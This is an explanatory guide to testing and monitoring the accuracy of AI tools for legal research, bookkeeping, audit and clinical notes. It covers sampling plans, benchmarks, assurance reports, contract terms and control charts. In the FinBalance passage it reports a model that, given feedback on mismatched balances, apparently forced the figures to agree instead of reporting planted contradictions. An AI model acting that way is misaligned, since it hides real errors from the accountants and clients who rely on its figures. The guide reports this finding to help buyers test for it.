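| Does it exist? | Look up the citation and compare quotations with the source | Whether an unmatched citation is invented, mistyped or missing from the database |
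| Does it say that? | Find the likely passage and suggest whether it supports the claim | Whether the passage supports the whole claim, with its conditions and exceptions |
| Is it good law? | Flag later cases and amendments | Whether a later decision affects this particular point |
| Does it apply? | Compare the court and date with those of the matter | Whether the authority is binding and fits the facts and procedure |

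Language models can suggest answers to the second question cheaply, but Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that an expert confirm those answers for high-risk claims, because automated graders make some of the same mistakes as the tools they grade. The firm should also have a lawyer check a sample of the propositions the software passed.

Similar software can help people check summaries of witness testimony. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that extracts facts from a transcript, marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary described a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited testimony supported only the amount. The prototype could save a lawyer much of the searching, but a language model also compiles the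 list of facts, so anything it overlooks can be missing from both the list and the summary.

Good test results may justify lighter checks on internal work. According to Williams, the American Bar Association's guidance allows less verification when earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But the person who signs a court brief still has to check every authority in it.

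### Building a private question set from closed matters

A firm can check whether a tool misses authorities by testing it on a closed matter. The firm, its opponent and sometimes a judge have already done the research, so the firm can compare the tool's answer with the authorities they found. Checking a sample of the propositions in the answer can't reveal omissions, because finding them means redoing the research.

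For each practice area, the firm should draw matters at random from its records. For each matter, a lawyer writes the question as it first arrived, with the facts known then, the jurisdiction and the date. A second lawyer prepares the reference answer from the firm's research, the other side's briefs and any ruling. The answer lists the authorities that a competent memo must cite, including those against the client. The second lawyer also checks whether the law has changed, because advice that was right in 2023 may be wrong now.

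Closed matters are still confidential, so the firm has to check its duties to the client, remove identifying details and confirm how the vendor will store the questions. Changing names won't affect the correct answer, but changing a date or the type of party can.

Matters that ended in a published judgment make poor test questions because a research tool could find the judgment and copy its reasoning, which it could not do for a new client's matter. Advice files and settled disputes are safer. If the firm includes a matter with a published judgment, it should note whether the tool cited that judgment.

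To test whether the tool responds to the facts, the firm can also write a second version of some questions with one change that alters the correct answer, such as a different state or an earlier date. A tool that gives the same answer to both versions gets at least one wrong. A few questions should lack a necessary fact, so that the right response is to ask for it or give a conditional answer. The firm should report results on these altered questions separately.

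Suppose the reference answers for 40 matters contain 160 required authorities and the tool finds 120 of them. Its recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 81%, or somewhat wider if the misses cluster by matter. The firm should count missed controlling authorities separately, since a memo that cites four of five relevant cases may still be useless if the fifth overruled the others.

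The vendor can see the test questions once the firm runs them on a hosted product, so the firm should hold back a random half of the matters until the vendor releases a major update or the contract comes up for renewal. Each year, it can replace used questions with ones from newly closed matters.

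## Testing a tool for bookkeeping and audit work

Auditors have to judge thousands of records from a small sample, and their methods work equally well on software. A tool that assigns supplier invoices to accounts does the same job as a clerk, so a firm can test its work the way it would test a clerk's.

### Attribute sampling

Attribute sampling asks a yes-or-no question about each item, such as whether a manager approved a payment. The US standard, *AS 2315*, dates from 1983 and belongs to the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies. An auditor who wants to rely on the manager's approval as a control considers three numbers before drawing the sample. The tolerable rate is the highest share of unapproved payments, or deviations, at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The likely rate is the share the auditor expects to find. The third number is the accepted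 risk of relying on the control when the true deviation rate is above the tolerable rate, which auditors usually set at 5% or 10%.

The tolerable rate depends on what other evidence the auditor has. If the auditor relies heavily on the control and won't test it any other way, the standard suggests 5% or less. If there is other evidence, 10% or more may be reasonable. Likewise, a bookkeeping tool needs a lower limit if nobody reads its entries.

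The standard case is a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk. As in the acceptance tests described earlier, this requires 59 items without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%). The PCAOB's example rounds this to 60. It treats a sample with no deviations as acceptable and suggests rejecting one with two or more, but doesn't cover a sample with exactly one. A process with a 5% failure rate would produce at most one deviation in 60 items about 19% of the time, so a buyer who wants 95% confidence should not pass a tool that has one deviation.

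The tool's likely error rate matters because a test that allows no errors often rejects good tools. A tool that miscodes 1% of invoices has a 55% chance of passing if the buyer checks 59 invoices and allows no errors, but a 76% chance if the buyer plans from the start to check 93 and allow one error.

Several of the auditors' other rules are useful to buyers:

- If the auditor can't examine an item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, it ordinarily counts as a deviation.
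- A sample of recorded items can't reveal what nobody recorded. To find missing purchases, the auditor samples from another source, such as payments made after the month ended.
- A deviation is not necessarily an error in the accounts, since an unapproved payment may still be correct. If a firm tests whether staff reviewed the invoices its tool marked as doubtful, it learns how often the review happened, not how many entries were right.
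- IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international sampling standard, defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the rest. A vendor that dismisses a wrong entry as a one-off should have to demonstrate it.

### Why counting entries can mislead

Suppose a tool posts 1,000 entries worth 10 million in total, and ten are wrong. Nine are small, but the tenth records a 500,000 machine as a repair. The tool is 99% accurate by count, yet at least 5% of the value is in the wrong account, and the client's profit for the year is far too low. The 97.8% accuracy that Digits advertises also gives every test transaction the same weight, so the errors could be in office supplies or in the largest payments of the year.

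Monetary unit sampling deals with this by treating every unit of currency as an item. Each of the 10 million units has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the entry that contains it. The 59-item test still works, so if none of the selected units belongs to a wrong entry, the auditor can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the value is wrong.

Auditors often pick a random starting point and then take units at a fixed interval, here about 169,500. This is certain to include the machine, because its 500,000 units span more than one interval. A simple random sample of 59 entries would have had only a 6% chance of including it. Sampling by unit suits ledgers, where a few large entries often make up much of the value.

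When only part of an amount is wrong, the auditor applies the fraction that is wrong to the whole sampling interval. If an entry recorded at 40,000 should have been 30,000, a quarter of it is wrong, so the estimated error is a quarter of the interval, or about 42,000. The auditor adds up these estimates, allows for sampling error and compares the result with the tolerable misstatement, the largest monetary error the auditor could accept.

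The method is poor at finding amounts that were recorded too low. If the tool recorded an invoice for 500,000 as 500, the entry would have about a 0.3% chance of selection. A buyer can avoid this by selecting from the amounts on the suppliers' invoices instead of those in the ledger. The buyer should also draw an ordinary random sample, because a tool could miscode every small invoice and still have a low error rate by value.

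False alarms cost money too. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the books and tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. They priced most missed errors using the fines in Brazilian law and each false alarm at 250 reais of professional time. In one comparison, fixed rules combined with an AI agent found 9 more errors than the rules alone but raised 123 more false alarms. The combination was cheaper by 679 reais per company on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but it cost more in 45 of the 54 companies where the results differed. It would have cost more on average if each false alarm cost more than about 581 reais. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because a check on their scoring system failed. A buyer can still do the same calculation using its own staff's hourly cost.

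### Errors that carry forward

Bookkeeping errors also spread, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Suppose closing the books takes 20 steps, each of which needs a correct result from the one before. If each step is correct 99% of the time when its input is right, all 20 are correct only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To get the whole close right 95% of the time, each step would have to be correct about 99.7% of the time.

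In 2025, the research company Penrose ran a test called AccountingBench, in which it had language models close the books of a real software company for a year and compared the results with a certified accountant's work. The company had millions of dollars in revenue. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had interpreted the source data correctly, then had difficulty undoing the mistakes. Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentages don't describe current ones. Testing several months in a row is still a good idea, because a one-month trial would have missed the later errors.

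Some of these errors come from arithmetic that ordinary software could do. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could turn the invoices, bank statements and contracts of invented businesses into journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. DeepSeek Chat got only 6.7% right, but when the researchers' software added up its entries, 47.3% of the resulting balance sheets were correct. A product that calculates totals in its ledger avoids this kind of failure, so a model's score may be a poor guide to how the product performs.

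Automatic checks can also do harm. When the researchers told three of the models how far their balance sheets differed from their own entries, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some sets of documents contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total, which the model should have reported. After the same feedback, the share of these contradictions that Claude Haiku 4.5 identified fell by 52 points. It seems to have made the figures agree instead of investigating why they didn't. Buyers should test for this in any tool that has to make the books balance.

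### Accounting benchmarks in 2026

Newer tests give very different impressions of how good the models are. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Argon tied for first with a score of 91.1% on 101 tasks. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria on 160 tasks.

The later test had newer models, but its tasks are also very different. In one DualEntry task, the model has to choose the account for a $450 payment to an office supplies shop. In APEX-Accounting, the model gets a short request, such as reconciling two ledgers at month-end, and has to find an average of 7.5 relevant files among a company's records. The first kind of test is more relevant to a firm buying a tool that suggests a category for each transaction, and the second to a firm that wants software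 to close the month.

The DualEntry and APEX-Accounting percentages both include credit for imperfect work, so neither is the share of tasks done perfectly. DualEntry passes most answers that score at least 0.8 out of 1, and warns that a pass doesn't mean every detail was right. Some numerical answers can be off by 0.5%, which would be 50,000 on a balance of 10 million. In APEX-Accounting, a model earns credit for each criterion it meets, even if the finished work is unusable.

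Both tests also measured consistency. DualEntry ran each task three times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least twice. Grok 4.7 passed 88.1% of the tasks by that rule but only 74.3% in all three runs. On the harder APEX-Accounting tasks, the best model solved 21.5% at least once in eight attempts, and no model solved more than 2.6% every time. The at-least-once figure overstates how a model would perform at a bookkeeping firm, which runs each invoice only once.

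*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes about seven in ten failures of the top three models to faulty reasoning. For example, a model might notice a discrepancy and then leave it out of the final entry. Scores have risen since July, and the top score is now 71.5%, according to the benchmark's current results page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. But the test now has 100 tasks, so some of the increase may come from the change in tasks. Mercor still concludes that the models can't reliably close the books. Neither test is entirely independent of the industry, because Ramp, Mercor's partner on the benchmark, sells AI software to accountants, and DualEntry sells accounting software.

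### Whether audit firms measure the effect of AI

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But some had no written policy for this testing, and only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. The others relied on training and guidance to tell staff about the limitations.

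The firms did much less to find out how the tools affected audit quality afterwards. Slashdot's *Big Accounting Firms Fail To Track AI Impact on Audit Quality*, which excerpts a Financial Times report, quotes the regulator's finding of "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact". The firms were still developing ways to monitor this impact. According to a press report reposted by CAalley, a KPMG UK executive replied that quantifying the effect was a "subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitored how widely staff adopted its tools.

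Audit quality is hard to measure in full because it includes professional judgment and because nobody knows how many misstatements an audit missed. Adoption figures don't measure it either, but a firm can measure parts of it. The firm could plant known misstatements in a copy of a client's finished accounts, give the copy to some teams that use the tool and some that don't, and count how many of the misstatements each team finds.

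The regulator followed up in March 2026 with guidance on generative AI and agents. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and stresses that it was not a response to known failures. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four kinds of safeguard: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Together they should give "appropriate confidence" in the output, but how much of each a firm needs depends on professional judgment. A buyer therefore can't infer a tool's error rate from the fact that a large firm uses it or follows the guidance.

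### What SOC 1, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

Vendors often answer questions about accuracy with an assurance report or certificate. For these documents, assessors examine how the vendor runs its business, not how often the tool is wrong. The documents are still valuable, and the FRC found that all six firms considered the controls of outside vendors, sometimes by reading such reports.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What a buyer still doesn't know |
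|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | Controls at the vendor that could affect customers' financial statements | How many entries the tool gets wrong |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the vendor includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the tool chooses the right account |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's system for managing AI, including its risk assessments, responsibilities and monitoring | How any one product performs on the buyer's work |

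In a Type 1 SOC report, an independent accountant assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

Of the categories a SOC 2 report can cover, processing integrity comes closest to accuracy, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the accountant tests the vendor's controls rather than measuring its error rate. Suppose one control is that an employee reviews 100 coded invoices every month and reports the errors to a manager. If the employee did this every month, the control worked, even if 8 of the 100 invoices were wrong each time.

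The buyer should ask for the full report and read three parts of it. The scope shows whether the report covers the AI feature, which the vendor may have added after the period the report covers. The section on subcontractors shows whether the accountant left out the company that supplies the language model. If the list of controls that customers must operate includes reviewing every entry, a firm that posts entries unread isn't using the product as the accountant assumed. If the vendor monitors accuracy, the buyer can also ask for the monthly results.

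### A test plan for an invoice-coding tool

In this invented example, a firm handles 20,000 supplier invoices a year, worth 30 million, for 80 clients. The firm will accept the tool if it gets the account, period, tax category or amount wrong on fewer than 5% of invoices, and if those invoices make up less than 2% of the total value. The firm tests the tool on a copy of last year's books so that mistakes can't reach a client.

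The firm draws two samples from the invoices its clients received rather than from the ledger, so that the samples can include invoices the tool never recorded. The first is 124 randomly chosen invoices, with two errors allowed. A tool that gets 1% of invoices wrong would pass this test 87% of the time. The second consists of the invoices containing 236 randomly chosen units of currency, with one error allowed. Some large invoices will be selected more than once, so the accountants will have slightly fewer than 360 invoices to check. Two accountants independently code each invoice using the original document and the client's accounting policy, without seeing the tool's answer. If each accountant spends five minutes per invoice, the work takes up to 60 hours in total.

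Next, the firm lets the tool process three consecutive months without correcting it, starting each month from the tool's own closing balances. At each month-end, it compares the totals:

- The number and value of invoices received should equal those the tool posted, rejected or sent to a person. If clients received 1,700 invoices and the tool posted 1,640 and queued 55, five are missing.
- The balance owed to each major supplier should match the supplier's own statement.
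- Opening balances plus the month's movements should equal closing balances. ICAEW's *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, a post on the institute's site, lists this among the things that accountants need to be certain about.
- The bank balance in the ledger should match the bank statement, after allowing for payments in transit.

These comparisons take little effort because software can run them on every transaction. They can find missing invoices, duplicates and wrong amounts, but not entries posted to the wrong account. These totals would all still be correct with the 500,000 machine recorded as a repair. The firm should also read any entries in suspense or "miscellaneous" accounts, where a tool might put a difference it can't reconcile.

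The firm then plants 50 faulty invoices among several hundred sound ones and counts how many the tool stops or sends to a person. The faulty invoices might include a duplicate with a slightly different invoice number, a total that doesn't match its lines, a delivery that belongs in the next month, and an owner's holiday billed to the company. The firm should write each kind of fault in several ways. In one of Theodoro and Theodoro's tests, fixed rules missed all 15 late deliveries because the stamps gave the month as a word, a format the rules couldn't read. The AI agent found all 15, but it found only 20 of 45 reworded faults of other kinds. The firm should also count how many sound invoices the tool stops.

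The results might look like this.

| Test | Requirement set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 124 random invoices | No more than 2 wrong | 2 wrong: pass |
| 236 random units of currency | No more than 1 in a wrong entry | 7 in wrong entries: fail |
| Three month-ends | Every difference in the totals explained | All explained: pass |
| 50 planted faults | At least 40 stopped | 43 stopped: pass |
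| 400 sound invoices | No more than 20 stopped | 12 stopped: pass |

A firm that had counted only invoices would have bought the tool. The value sample suggests that about 3% of the money, or 890,000 a year, is coded to the wrong account. If the accountants find that all seven selected units belong to equipment purchases the tool treated as expenses, the firm could have a person code every invoice above the client's threshold for recording equipment as an asset. It would then need to test the tool on a new sample of the remaining invoices, because it chose that rule after seeing which invoices the tool got wrong.

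## Writing the error rate into the contract and checking it in use

A tool that passes the buyer's test in March may make twice as many errors by September, and under many vendors' standard terms the buyer would have to keep paying for it. To avoid this, the buyer can write the error rate and a method of measuring it into the contract, then keep measuring it while the tool is in use.

### What the standard terms promise

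Vendors often disclaim accuracy in their terms. Everlaw, which sells document review software, gives no warranty in its *Customer Terms of Service* that AI output is accurate, complete or reliable. Under DISCO's *AI Supplementary Terms*, customers of its review software must "review and validate any Output", and the company's service level agreement doesn't apply to AI features. Service level agreements usually cover uptime, according to BCLP's *Reviewing SaaS Agreements in the Age of AI*, so a tool that stays online would meet them even if its output were wrong.

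Sales claims made outside the contract may not help the buyer either. Customers who accept Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026), which govern free trials, or Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) confirm that they have not relied on statements outside the agreement. A firm that chose a tool because a salesperson quoted 98% accuracy could find it hard to sue over that figure.

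Thomson Reuters warrants that its online services will materially conform to their documentation, and Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2025), a superseded version of its paid terms, contained a similar warranty. If the documentation or specifications state the error rate and how it is measured, the buyer has a promise it can enforce.

The buyer also needs to know which document prevails if two conflict. Thomson Reuters' *Additional Terms for Services with AI Functionality for Tax, Audit and Accounting* (2026) put the order form first, but its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) rank the company's AI usage policy above the order form, and the company can change that policy by posting a new version. A buyer should therefore ask for a sentence giving the accuracy clause priority over everything else.

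### Defining a breach

*The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, an article from the US law firm Shumaker, recommends replacing phrases such as "industry leading" with tests that the tool must pass before deployment and after updates. The clause should set a numerical threshold, name the unit and the severity grades, attach the marking guide, and specify who draws the sample, marks it and settles disputes. Another law firm, Wiggin (2025), advises against one-off pass/fail tests because results vary between runs.

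Suppose the buyer's test found 8 errors in 400 outputs, or 2%. A cautious vendor won't promise 2%, because a tool with a true rate of exactly 2% would exceed it in about 40% of samples by chance. The parties might instead agree on a limit of 4%, checked on 600 random outputs each quarter, with a breach at 33 errors or more. A tool with a true rate of 4% would reach 33 errors in about 4% of quarters, a tool with a rate of 6% in about 72%, and a tool with a rate of 8% in nearly all.

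Unlike the acceptance test, this clause puts the burden of proof on the buyer, who has to show that the tool has become worse. If the tool's error rate rose to 5%, it would be over the limit, but the buyer would be unable to prove a breach in about two quarters out of three. The buyer should therefore also ask for the right to end the contract at short notice without proving a breach.

### Permission to test and to share the results

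Some vendors restrict testing or the disclosure of results. PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026), which covers an AI scribe that runs on Nabla's software, bars customers from disclosing "the results of any benchmarking or performance testing" to any third party. A clinic could still test the scribe, but it could not share the results with other clinics or, if the clause is read literally, with an outside statistician. Document Crunch's *Customer Agreement* bars users of a contract review tool from monitoring its performance "for benchmarking or competitive-research related purposes". A monthly accuracy check may not count as benchmarking, but the buyer should ask the vendor to confirm that in writing.

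A ban on automated copying can also hinder a buyer's testing. Harvey's trial terms forbid attempts to scrape output by automated means, and Thomson Reuters forbids automatic downloading without written permission. A script that submits 200 test questions and saves the answers might breach either rule.

Vendors have some reason to restrict the publication of test results, since a competitor could publish a slanted test or results from an old version. A reasonable compromise would let the buyer test freely and share results in confidence with its advisers, insurers, regulators and the vendor's other customers. The buyer would give the vendor 30 days to respond before publishing anything, and would state the version tested and the date of the test.

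### Logs and help with investigations

To investigate an error, the buyer needs the input, the draft, the final version, the time, the version of the tool and any sources the tool retrieved. The vendor may not keep these records. PointClickCare keeps no audit logs of customers' use of its scribe, and the system permanently deletes transcripts after a period the customer selects, so a clinic has to export anything it wants to keep.

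When the buyer reports a serious error, the contract should require the vendor to preserve the relevant records, explain the cause by a fixed date, and identify other outputs that the same fault may have affected. It should also require the vendor to tell the buyer about faults that other customers find. Allens' *AI procurement guide 2025* (2025) similarly recommends that the arrangement include triggers for notifying the buyer of AI incidents.

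### Changes to the model

Standard terms may not require the vendor to announce a change to the model, the search or the instructions. Everlaw promises an email only if a change "materially reduces functionality", which might not cover a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Under its terms, Thomson Reuters can change its services as long as their fundamental nature stays the same.

The buyer can ask for 30 days' notice of any change that could affect outputs, early access to the new version for testing, and the option to stay on the version it originally tested for another 90 days. Under Harvey's 2025 terms, a customer who reasonably objected to a change in the contract's wording could ask to keep the old wording until its order ended, and could leave with a refund of unused fees if Harvey did not resolve the objection. A buyer could ask for the same rights when the model changes.

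A permanent freeze is harder to justify. The buyer would miss improvements and security fixes, and the vendor would have to maintain an extra version. The vendor may also be unable to keep the version frozen if another company supplies the model and withdraws it. Thomson Reuters warns in its AI terms that its tools may use third-party models.

### Remedies

Shumaker suggests remediation, service credits and exit rights for tools that fall short. The buyer could combine these in stages. After a breach, the vendor would have ten working days to explain the cause and 30 days to pass a new test, and the buyer would get a discount until the tool passes. If the tool failed again, the buyer could leave with a refund of prepaid fees.

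Vendor contracts usually limit compensation for the harm that errors cause. Thomson Reuters' 2023 terms offer only repair or replacement when an online service does not match its documentation. They also cap most damages at a year's charges and exclude penalties, interest and taxes imposed by an authority, which are the losses an accounting firm is most likely to suffer from a wrong tax return. A firm that pays 20,000 a year for a tool could recover at most 20,000 under such a cap, even if the tool's errors cost a client 300,000. The right to stop using the tool quickly may be worth more to the firm than this limited compensation.

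Some contract terms make the customer compensate the vendor. A PointClickCare customer must cover the company's losses from injury claims that arise because the customer failed to correct the AI scribe's errors. A clinic should show such a clause to its insurer before signing. A firm can also weaken its own position by breaking the vendor's terms. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using the tools to help provide professional advice unless a qualified professional reviews it first, so a firm that skipped the review would be in breach.

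### The vendor's objections and what buyers have obtained

Vendors can't control what customers put into their tools. An AI scribe will do badly if the microphone is under a pile of papers, and a legal research tool may fail if the lawyer leaves out the jurisdiction. The contract can exclude inputs that fall below an agreed standard, such as recordings that a person couldn't follow either. The buyer should count these exclusions, because a vendor that can exclude 15% of the sample can meet almost any error limit.

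Vendors also object to the cost of taking on liability. Everlaw's terms state that its fees would be substantially higher if it took on more. That is probably true, and a buyer may prefer a cheap tool with a good right to end the contract over an expensive one with a generous warranty.

Most negotiated contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know what vendors have conceded. Everlaw's online terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement, which suggests that some terms are negotiable. PointClickCare tells customers that it has no authority to negotiate Nabla's licence.

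Governments have published the clearest examples of such contract terms. According to AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), a bulletin from the Australian government's lawyers, the government published model AI clauses in March 2025 that buyers can adapt for other agreements. Under these clauses, a seller that uses AI to provide services must check the accuracy of its outputs and keep detailed records. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* notes that the seller must hand over those records only while it is using AI to deliver the services, and suggests considering a longer duty. This limit matters because errors often come to light later. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) objects that the clauses overlook the role of the buyer, who often supplies the data. The clauses show what a large buyer asks for, but not how often sellers agree.

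### A routine after purchase

Health bodies increasingly expect this kind of checking. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on using AI responsibly, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that health systems should ask whether vendors can validate tools locally, and should also make someone responsible for monitoring and test quality regularly. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* says that its published values for AI documentation are not universal pass marks. Organisations should set thresholds from a local baseline and revisit them as their mix of cases changes.

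A buyer can do most of this checking with a monthly sample, a fixed set of test cases and a log of reported errors. For the sample, the buyer draws outputs at random and has people mark the unedited drafts using the original marking guide. The buyer can also include a few outputs from the first test, without telling the markers, to see whether the marking has become stricter or more lenient.

The test cases should include ordinary work, difficult work and every serious error found so far. The buyer reruns them after each announced change, and once a quarter in case the vendor has made an unannounced one. It should compare the results case by case, because even if the old and new versions each fail 6 cases out of 100, the new one may have corrected five old failures and introduced five new ones. Running the set twice on the same version shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.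 The buyer should leave all these results out of the error rate, as with other hand-picked cases.

### A control chart for 200 outputs a month

A control chart is a graph of the monthly error count with a line at the expected number and a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. Suppose a buyer marks 200 outputs a month and expects 2% to contain an error, or four on average. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

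**4 + 3 × √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 9.9**

The buyer should therefore investigate if it finds ten or more errors. If it finds eight or nine, it can immediately mark another 200 outputs and investigate if those contain seven or more errors.

| Errors in 200 outputs | Chance if the rate is still 2% | Chance if it has doubled to 4% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 95.1% | 45.0% | Record the count |
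| 8 or 9 | 4.2% | 26.9% | Mark another 200 |
| 10 or more | 0.7% | 28.1% | Investigate |

With only the limit of ten errors, the buyer would notice a doubling of the error rate after 3.6 monthly samples on average, with a 14% chance of missing it for six months. Taking an extra sample after eight or nine errors reduces the average to 2.1 months and the chance of missing it for six months to about 2%. False alarms would occur about once every seven years.

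Smaller increases take much longer to notice. If the rate rose to 3%, the monthly count would reach ten in only 8% of months, so the buyer should also add up the errors over six months. At a 2% rate, 1,200 outputs would contain 24 errors on average, and the total would reach 35 only about 2% of the time. At 3%, it would reach 35 about 60% of the time.

A buyer that can mark only 50 outputs a month would expect one error a month and could investigate when it finds four in a month. It would then take about seven months on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. That is too slow if an error could seriously injure someone, and in that case the buyer should investigate every serious error.

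An alarm can have causes other than a worse tool, so the buyer should first check the marking, then whether the month's work was harder than usual, and then whether the vendor changed anything. Two months in a row without errors would also be suspicious, since at an error rate of 2% even one such month has less than a 2% chance of occurring. The tool may have improved, or the markers may have stopped looking carefully.

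### Why reported errors undercount the true number

An error reaches the log only if someone notices it, recognises it as the tool's mistake and takes the time to report it. Most busy people will correct a wrong date without reporting it. Suppose a tool makes 500 errors a year, and reviewers notice 60% of them and report one in five of those. The log will contain 60 errors, or 12% of the total.

The log can also hide a change. If the tool's errors doubled to 1,000 but staff grew tired of reporting and logged only one in ten of those they noticed, the log would still contain 60 errors. If a manager reminded everyone to report errors, the number logged could double without any change in the tool.

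The log is still useful for finding kinds of error that a small sample would miss, and each serious report can become a new test case. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in JAMA on the Joint Commission guidance, recommends including AI incidents in existing safety reporting systems and sending independent organisations confidential reports with identifying details removed. An organisation that received reports from several clinics could recognise a recurring fault that each clinic might see only once and dismiss.

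### Checking that reviewers still review

The share of errors that the buyer's staff catch can fall even if the tool doesn't change. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Ontario's auditor general wants clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each AI note before it enters the patient's record. This makes clear who is responsible, but a tired doctor can still confirm a note without reading it.

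Unedited drafts are an ambiguous sign because many may be fine as written. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a Hawaii pilot in which clinicians reported that 104 of 494 notes (21.1%) needed no editing. A change over time is more informative. If one doctor's share of unedited drafts rises from 20% to 60% while the monthly samples show no improvement in the tool, someone should ask why. The buyer can also keep measuring the catch rate from the signed versions, as in the clinical test.

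A very short review time shows that the doctor did not review the note, because nobody can read 300 words in five seconds. But a note that stays open for ten minutes may not have been reviewed either, because the doctor may have been on the phone.

The organisation can also keep planting errors, as it did when setting its limit. It should tell staff that it does this, though not when or where, and that it will use the results to improve the review process. Secret tests would damage trust once someone discovered them, and knowing about the planted errors may encourage staff to read carefully. Clinics can plant errors in mock records to keep them away from real patients, although staff may read those records more carefully than real ones.

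If an organisation plants five errors a month and reviewers catch 36 of the 60 planted in a year, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 71%. Sixty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem in the whole group, but far too few to rank individual reviewers. If the rate is low, the organisation should first find out whether reviewers have enough time and can easily open the source documents.

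### What a small practice can do

A practice with two doctors or three accountants can't mark 200 outputs a month, but it can pool its results with others that use the same version for similar work. Forty outputs are too few to be much use on their own, but if ten practices each find no errors in 40, their combined error rate is probably below 0.75%. The combined figure could still hide errors specific to one practice, caused by something such as an unusual accent or a poor microphone. The practices also need permission to share results, which PointClickCare's standard terms would not give them.

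A small buyer can also rely partly on testing by a public or professional body. Canada's national programme offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded 12-month scribe licence from a list of approved vendors. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that a national advisory group set the requirements and took part in testing the vendors, so each province did not have to repeat the work. A practice should ask for the error counts and the version tested, because it can't learn either from the approval alone.

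Professional bodies' evaluations may not measure error rates. ICAEW's *"Data Audit & Analysis" Software Evaluation* (2020) assessed an audit product on matters such as security, data processing and usability, and warned that suitability depends on each user's requirements.

If neither option is available, the practice can use the tool only for work that someone can check completely. A sole practitioner could use a research tool to find cases but read every case before citing it. A bookkeeper could let software match bank transactions, because the balances will reveal many mistakes, but still code equipment purchases by hand. A doctor could use an AI scribe for routine follow-up visits, read each note before the next patient comes in, and write notes for complicated medication reviews without it.
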